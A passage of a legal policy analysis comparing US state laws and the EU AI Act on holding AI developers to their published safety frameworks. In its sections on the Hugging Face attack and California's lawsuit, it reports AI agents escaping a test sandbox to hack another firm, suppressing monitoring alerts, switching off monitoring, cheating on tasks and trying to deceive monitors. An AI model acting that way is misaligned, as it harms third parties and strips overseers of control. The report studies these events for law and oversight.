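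Both systems come closest to the Gujarat arrangement in their rules on public authorities. Under the Europrivacy transfer scheme, the Garante could ask the Indian payroll company for its records and compare them with the certifier's conclusions. The authority behind a CBPR agent can investigate that agent under domestic law. But these powers are for checking when something seems wrong, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that someone would repeat a random share of their work.

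A supervisor could keep a list of auditors, assign one to each applicant and pay the auditor from a fund financed by fees, all without a foreign government's permission. It could refuse a certificate to any firm that did not accept the auditor. Repeating the auditor's tests abroad would be harder, though private staff could do it with the firm's consent. No international scheme described here has tried all these measures together. The outside auditors that six American AI companies accepted in September 2026 will have the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe if the companies choose and pay them.

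## US laws that hold developers to their published safety statements

California takes a more direct route than certification. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Unlike binding corporate rules, which the Garante would approve in advance, the framework needs no prior approval, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks it.

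The attorney general also enforces general consumer protection law, which covers misleading safety statements even if no statute required the company to make them. California used that older law to sue OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents hacked another firm.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

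A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages such risks. Among other matters, it has to cover:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights against theft
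- its response to safety incidents
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight

The law sets the topics but leaves the content largely to the developer. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not set a minimum number of outside tests. A cautious lawyer could therefore draft a framework that the developer would find easy to comply with.

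The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and the 30-day deadline is looser than Anthropic's own deadline for publishing changes. But the rule does force a company to explain the change, and the old framework binds the company until it makes the change.

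Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

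Suppose a developer announces that it tested for six weeks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the tests stopped after two. If the company's spokesman relied on a log that someone had filled in wrongly, the exception would probably protect the company. If he never asked the testing team, he may have been sincere, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable.

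Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to show that a breach of the framework misled or injured anyone.

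The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under that clause. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a breach has to persuade the attorney general to sue.

A company also has some control over which of its promises count as part of the framework. For example, the duty to comply may not cover a promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and not in its separate compliance document. The ban on false statements also covers what a company tells the public about catastrophic risk in a blog post or an interview.

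### Which foreign developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither definition depends on where the developer is based, so the law's text covers foreign companies too.

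DeepSeek probably did not meet the computing threshold when it became famous. A standard estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek's newer models may have used much more. Its revenue is hard to establish from outside, and the total would probably include the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, because companies under common control are affiliates.

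Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, easily passes the revenue test, with sales of more than $100 billion a year. Whether it counts as a large frontier developer therefore depends on how much computation it used to train its largest model. If Alibaba did not publish that figure, the attorney general would have to establish it to show that the law applied.

SB 53's threshold also measures computation rather than danger. DeepSeek attracted attention because its models came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. A foreign developer that trains efficiently can stay outside the law even if its model is as capable as one the law covers. Even if the law covers a foreign developer, the attorney general needs a court with jurisdiction over that developer.

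### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and follow them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

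The version that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own protocol allowed it, with penalties of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. It also expressly covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This wording is better suited to covering a foreign developer such as DeepSeek than SB 53, which does not specify its territorial reach, because it ties the duty to the service that New Yorkers use.

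Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Under SB 53, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, so the attorney general may learn of a breach only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company itself. An annual auditor could compare the company's testing records with its framework. But an auditor the developer chooses and pays would have the same reason to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had before the trial.

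### Federal attempts to override state law

Some members of Congress and the Trump administration want a single national AI policy to replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add an override of state laws to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out.

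In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The FTC provision also applies poorly to SB 53, which regulates what developers publish about risk rather than their models' answers.

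Congress was still considering narrower overrides of state law in mid-2026. The KIDS Act, a children's safety bill, would displace state rules on AI chatbots, among other things, and 44 attorneys general opposed it in May, according to a page of press releases from the California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement* (2026).

Federal efforts to override state AI laws threaten deception law less than SB 53. The proposed 2025 moratorium made exceptions for laws that apply to businesses generally, as state deception laws do. If Congress did override the AI statutes, states would probably keep the power to sue a developer for a false safety claim. But developers would no longer have to publish a safety framework, and they could avoid deception claims by saying less.

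### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and the company did so as a precaution.

The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. It had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB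 53.

The disagreement was mostly about how to read one sentence that OpenAI had written. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them. SB 53 contains no such rule, and a company facing a penalty would argue that it deserves the benefit of the doubt. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague commitments. A legislature could remove that reason by requiring unclear commitments to be interpreted as an ordinary reader would understand them.

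OpenAI's reply also depended on its own autonomy tests, which an outsider could not repeat. The Midas Project worked from public documents, so it could show at most that the release did not seem to match the framework. The attorney general could have demanded the test results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. The models were running as AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped from the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the company's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging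 Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that some AI safety experts thought the attack might show a breach of OpenAI's own framework, because the models may have entered a risk category that required the company to pause development temporarily. If they are right and OpenAI did not pause, this would be a more serious example of what SB 53 penalises than a dispute over one programming model. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has entered the category, and the experts based their view on the agents' actions rather than on OpenAI's internal tests.

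It is less clear that the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident that OpenAI had to report. SB 53's definition covers both a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury and harm on the scale of a catastrophe. No one has shown that the attack caused either. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, though apparently for hacking ability rather than deception.

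OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This disclosure fits the definition better, but an attorney general would still have to prove that the behaviour was deceptive and that it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows up to 100 more to be added.

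California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning they harm or endanger a considerable number of people.

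The main statement that California calls misleading is about how OpenAI ran its tests. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also disputes OpenAI's broader promises about safety and security, alleging that "in truth" the company developed and tested models that disobeyed instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them.

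The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. It is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint also cites the intrusion into Australian government websites, and the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

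None of the accounts by the Associated Press, NPR, CBS News, the Los Angeles Times or IBTimes UK mentions a claim under SB 53. The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. California could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices and so lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. But the case as reported is mainly about unsafe testing and misleading assurances, and a win for California would not necessarily settle whether a developer must obey its own framework.

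Bonta may have had good reasons to choose the older law. He can argue that assurances of constant oversight were false without interpreting OpenAI's thresholds, and the nuisance claim covers dangerous conduct even where the company had promised nothing. A claim under SB 53 would also require evidence about OpenAI's internal decisions that he says the company has withheld. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's report as cited in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

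California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. These would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up the profits.

The civil penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Courts have sometimes counted misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a surgical mesh case. The total was so large because the company had sent out so many deceptive marketing materials.

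OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The company denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

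No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some force as a complaint of unequal treatment, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. It is a weaker defence against the charge of deception, because if OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests constantly and it did not, the statement would be false regardless of what happened at other laboratories.

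### How deception law treats a safety promise

OpenAI's alleged assurances of strict controls and constant oversight would be fairly easy to test because they describe how the company was working at the time, and a court can compare them with the company's records. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The admission is the kind of evidence California would need, although it does not prove that any particular assurance was false.

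Many safety statements are opinions, such as a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate. An opinion may be deceptive if the developer does not hold it, or if the developer hides facts that would change how a reasonable person understood it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. The US Supreme Court explained this rule in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors. Courts need not use the same rule for statements to consumers, but the reasoning readily applies to them. A developer that calls its monitoring adequate without mentioning that its own researchers have warned otherwise has left out something that readers would want to know.

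Vague praise is legally safer for a company than a specific claim, because courts treat terms such as "the best" or "world-class" as puffery, sales talk that no sensible buyer takes as fact. DeepSeek's promise of "rigorous model testing" is close to puffery, although it would be false if the company had done no testing at all. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC could likewise ask for evidence from an AI developer that claims its model is safe for hospitals.

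Hedged wording makes a broken promise harder to prove. To show that Anthropic had broken its promise to "strongly consider pausing", a supervisor would have to prove that the company never considered pausing. But a hedge protects a developer only if readers are likely to notice it, because the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it gives. A warning deep in a long document may not correct a bold claim in an announcement. In the dispute over Anthropic's old pledge to pause, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable reader's understanding came from the written exceptions or from the assurances employees reportedly gave.

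A company can honestly make a promise about its future conduct and break it a year later. A private person who sues for fraud over the broken promise usually has to prove that the company never meant to keep it. The FTC's policy does not require such proof. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that a practice was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to.

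When a developer openly reserves the right to change a promise, it is hard to challenge the developer for breaking that promise after it has announced a change. If Anthropic publishes a new policy on Monday and acts under it on Tuesday, it has not misled anyone about its conduct on Tuesday. But if the company leaves the old policy on its website for a month after it stops following it, that policy is a false statement about its current practice.

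A developer could also object that a safety framework is part of a public debate about AI rather than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after the activist Marc Kasky sued it over letters and press releases that defended conditions in the factories making its shoes. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2002. It held that the statements were commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience of potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

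The *Nike* ruling would help California against OpenAI, because a statement about how a company tests its products is also a factual claim about its own operations. The ruling would help less with a chief executive's essay about the future of humanity.

Whether a safety promise is material depends on who reads it. Few people who use ChatGPT to plan a holiday are likely to have chosen it because of OpenAI's safety framework. A hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records has far more reason to care whether the developer can control its agents. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so it would not have to produce a customer like the hospital, but a developer with good lawyers would try to rebut that presumption.

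Deception law also fits poorly with the main harms that AI safety is concerned with. It protects people who might rely on a statement, but a dangerous model can injure people who have never heard of its developer. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack and lost control of its servers even if OpenAI had published no assurances. California's nuisance claim covers such harm because it targets the conduct itself. But because the claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised, it would also allow a court to impose a standard that the company never accepted.

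California's case against the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how the state handles a broken security promise when more specific laws also apply. In 2023 someone stole data about nearly 7 million of the company's users. Attorney General Bonta sued in May 2026, alleging that 23andMe claimed to meet the highest industry standards for security when it did not. His office cites the Unfair Competition Law along with laws on genetic information, data security, privacy and false advertising. The state could compare 23andMe's conduct with known defences against a common type of attack. AI developers have fewer agreed standards for controlling agents, so a court may have to rely more on what each company has said about its own methods.

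### Other states and the FTC

At least eight states sued OpenAI before California did, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 names Sam Altman personally along with five OpenAI companies and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four of its ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices, and the others include negligence and product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Courts in these cases could still decide questions that matter for safety frameworks, such as when an AI company's general assurances become specific enough to mislead.

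Other attorneys general have concentrated on the attack. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to Altman, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office summarised their position as being that OpenAI could not or would not make its products safe. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then issued a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the office requested the name of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern. These people could show what OpenAI knew when it made its public assurances, but some employees may hesitate to raise concerns if they expect a state government to learn their names.

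The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Such investigations can take years and need not end in a case. The FTC also does not have to act on outside complaints, such as *In re OpenAI* (2024), in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices.

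California may get answers sooner through its lawsuit. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, says a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He says discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warns that the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial.

California also has leverage over OpenAI that it would not have over a foreign developer. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and needed approval from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. In return, it signed a legally binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

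All these suits and subpoenas are against an American company subject to American courts. They can establish whether a false assurance about AI testing breaks the law, and perhaps how closely a company must follow its own framework. If DeepSeek gave Californians the same assurance, Bonta could make the same legal argument, but DeepSeek has no American headquarters where he could send a subpoena, and no restructuring that needs his approval.

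## The EU AI Act's code of practice and authorised representatives

The EU's AI Act makes it somewhat easier to reach a company such as DeepSeek, because it requires many developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU who deals with the authorities on the developer's behalf. The Act also lets developers write some of their own rules. Under a voluntary code of practice, a developer drafts its own safety framework and files it with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The developer then uses its adherence to the code to show that it complies with the law.

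The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### Which developers the Act covers

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, so other companies can build it into their own products. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is called a provider.

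Every provider has the four duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content it used for training

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold also given in the summary *EU AI Act*. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about a third of the EU threshold, so the company's newer models are more likely to be covered in Europe than in California. The Commission can also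 designate a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack, as Nemko Digital summarises. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). These Article 55 duties apply whatever the developer has promised, so a developer cannot escape them by publishing no safety framework, as it largely can with deception law.

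Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include the DeepSeek models that Italians downloaded in January 2025.

### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, by written mandate, before it places a model on the EU market. Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR and several other EU laws have similar requirements.

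Suppose a developer in Singapore sells Europeans access to a model with systemic risk and appoints a law firm in Dublin as its authorised representative. The firm must check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the firm must supply the information needed to show compliance and cooperate in any action the Office takes. The Office may address the firm instead of the developer, so it can still pursue its questions if the developer does not reply.

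The law firm must also give up the job if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, and it must immediately tell the AI Office why. If a law firm in Dublin resigned because it had never received any test results, the AI Office would learn something that an outsider could hardly have discovered. But the developer chooses and pays its representative, so the firm has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by a factory in Gujarat. A law firm can also check that a safety assessment exists more easily than it can judge whether the tests were any good.

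The representative of a model provider seems to face no fine under the Act for neglecting these tasks. The fines in the European Commission's *Article 101* apply only to providers. The Act has separate penalty rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains, and the rules for high-risk AI systems do provide for fines on representatives.

The Act also does not make the representative pay the developer's fines. If the Commission fined the developer in Singapore €15 million, the law firm in Dublin would owe nothing. Under binding corporate rules, by contrast, the manufacturer in Milan is liable for its subsidiary. The authorised representative gives the AI Office an address and a set of documents in Europe, but not a local party that is liable for the developer.

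### The exemption for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run the model without the developer. The provider of such a model need not appoint a representative, keep the technical documentation or write the explanation for companies that build on the model. To qualify for these exemptions, the provider must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that others can use, change and redistribute it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of the model's training content.

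The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models under permissive licences, so it may not need a representative for a model without systemic risk. For a model with systemic risk, DeepSeek needs a representative and must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The exemption is reasonable because many open-weight models come from researchers and small firms that could not easily pay a representative. But it may leave the AI Office with nobody in Europe to contact about the duties that remain. A model's classification also depends heavily on how much computation the developer used, which the developer knows best. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a foreign developer that fails to do so could look exempt for some time.

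### How the code of practice works

Independent experts drafted the code after consulting with companies and other interested groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

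If the developer in Singapore signed that chapter, it would write a safety framework for its models. The framework has to set out how the company identifies systemic risks, the level at which it considers a risk unacceptable, and the safeguards it will use. The company chooses that level itself, as it would under the Seoul commitments. But the code lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

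The company then gives the AI Office the full framework. Before it releases a model in Europe, it normally submits a model report showing how it applied the framework to that model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Soares (2026) points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signatories also promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. If a signatory revises its framework, it has to send the AI Office the new version and explain the changes.

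The public sees much less than the AI Office does:

| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The public |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build on the model |
| Safety framework (under the code) | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
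| Model report (under the code) | The same as for the safety framework |
| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers publish their frameworks but gives the attorney general no right to approve or routinely receive a fuller version. Watchdog groups can therefore find breaches more easily in California, while the AI Office can more easily recognise breaches that the public documents do not reveal. The two regimes complement each other for developers covered by both.

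Signing the code does not make the developer's framework legally binding. Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives firms a formal presumption of compliance. The code itself carries no such presumption. If the developer in Singapore skips a test that its framework requires, the Commission cannot fine it for that alone, whereas California could under SB 53. The Commission has to find that the company violated the Act, for instance by failing to evaluate the model or to reduce a systemic risk. The skipped test would be strong evidence of a violation, since the company had itself described the test as part of how it complies.

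An advantage of this weaker link is that Article 55 still binds signatories that weaken their frameworks. They can choose their methods, but the Commission can object if a revised framework no longer covers the risks adequately. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no other rule required a pause.

Developers also have a reason to sign the code, since a company that does not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and may face more questions from the AI Office. This incentive is weaker than that of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, because a developer that refuses to sign the code can still sell its models in Europe, while a company outside the Framework needs another legal basis to receive data.

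### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen names, including IBM, Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Many of the others were small firms that probably had no model with systemic risk. (The 180 organisations that the Commission announced in July 2026 signed a different code, about labelling AI-generated content.)

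xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to the copyright provisions and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, and Meta cannot point to the code as evidence that it does.

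No large Chinese developer was on the August 2025 list, and the 2026 press coverage of the signatories does not name one either. A Chinese company could have joined later without attracting attention, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the known signatories. Their absence is consistent with the incentives. To sign, DeepSeek would have to give a European authority its full framework and test results, and it would receive little in return that it does not already have.

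The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. That may well be true of the American and European developers of the most capable models. But the Commission is assessing a scheme it promotes, and outsiders cannot check much of this claim because the frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office.

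### From a first question to a fine

If an engineer at the developer in Singapore knows that the company released a model without testing whether it could carry out cyberattacks, she can report this anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. A European company that builds on the model can file a complaint, but not anonymously. Members of the public also have a complaint form, but it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. A watchdog like the Midas Project would therefore have no dedicated form for complaining to the AI Office about OpenAI's safety duties. The AI Office's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also alert the office.

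The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. If these do not settle the matter, the Commission can send a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's authorised representative, such as a law firm in Dublin, may reply on its behalf.

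If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation that took effect in August 2026, lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because the company might otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

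The Commission chooses the experts and must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This removes much of the conflict of interest that affects privacy certificates. If a developer abroad, for example in Singapore, refuses access, the Commission cannot send inspectors there to copy the weights, so it would have to rely on a fine or on restricting the model in Europe.

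The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to put safeguards in place against a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach.

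The general power to request compliance in the European Commission's *Article 93* covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To demand new safeguards from the developer in Singapore, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The developer's failure to run the test would not be enough on its own. The Commission could still fine the developer for that failure or try to restrict the model, but it could not use the general compliance power to order the developer to run the test.

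Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

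Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. It is plausible that such an order would do so for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have many paying customers in Europe, but less clear for a company that gives its model away.

### Commitments that the Commission can make binding

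Article 93 also gives the Commission the Act's most direct way to make a company's own promise enforceable. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

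In the Singapore example, the AI Office might find that the model is good at breaking into computer networks. The developer could offer to have an independent laboratory test each new version and to withhold any version that exceeds a stated score. This would let the developer avoid an order to restrict the model, and would give the Commission a precise promise without a long dispute about what the Act requires. The developer could no longer drop the promise just by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

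Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with the commitments procedure in EU competition law, under which the Commission can fine companies that break their promises. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of web browsers. It left the choice screen out of an update for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The Commission had to prove only that Microsoft had broken its commitment, not that the missing screen had harmed competition.

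Competition law expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment, but the AI Act is less explicit. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a measure that the Commission requested, which may not cover a commitment that the company offered. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the company breaks its binding commitments, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act and is therefore punishable in itself. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have to prove the original violation.

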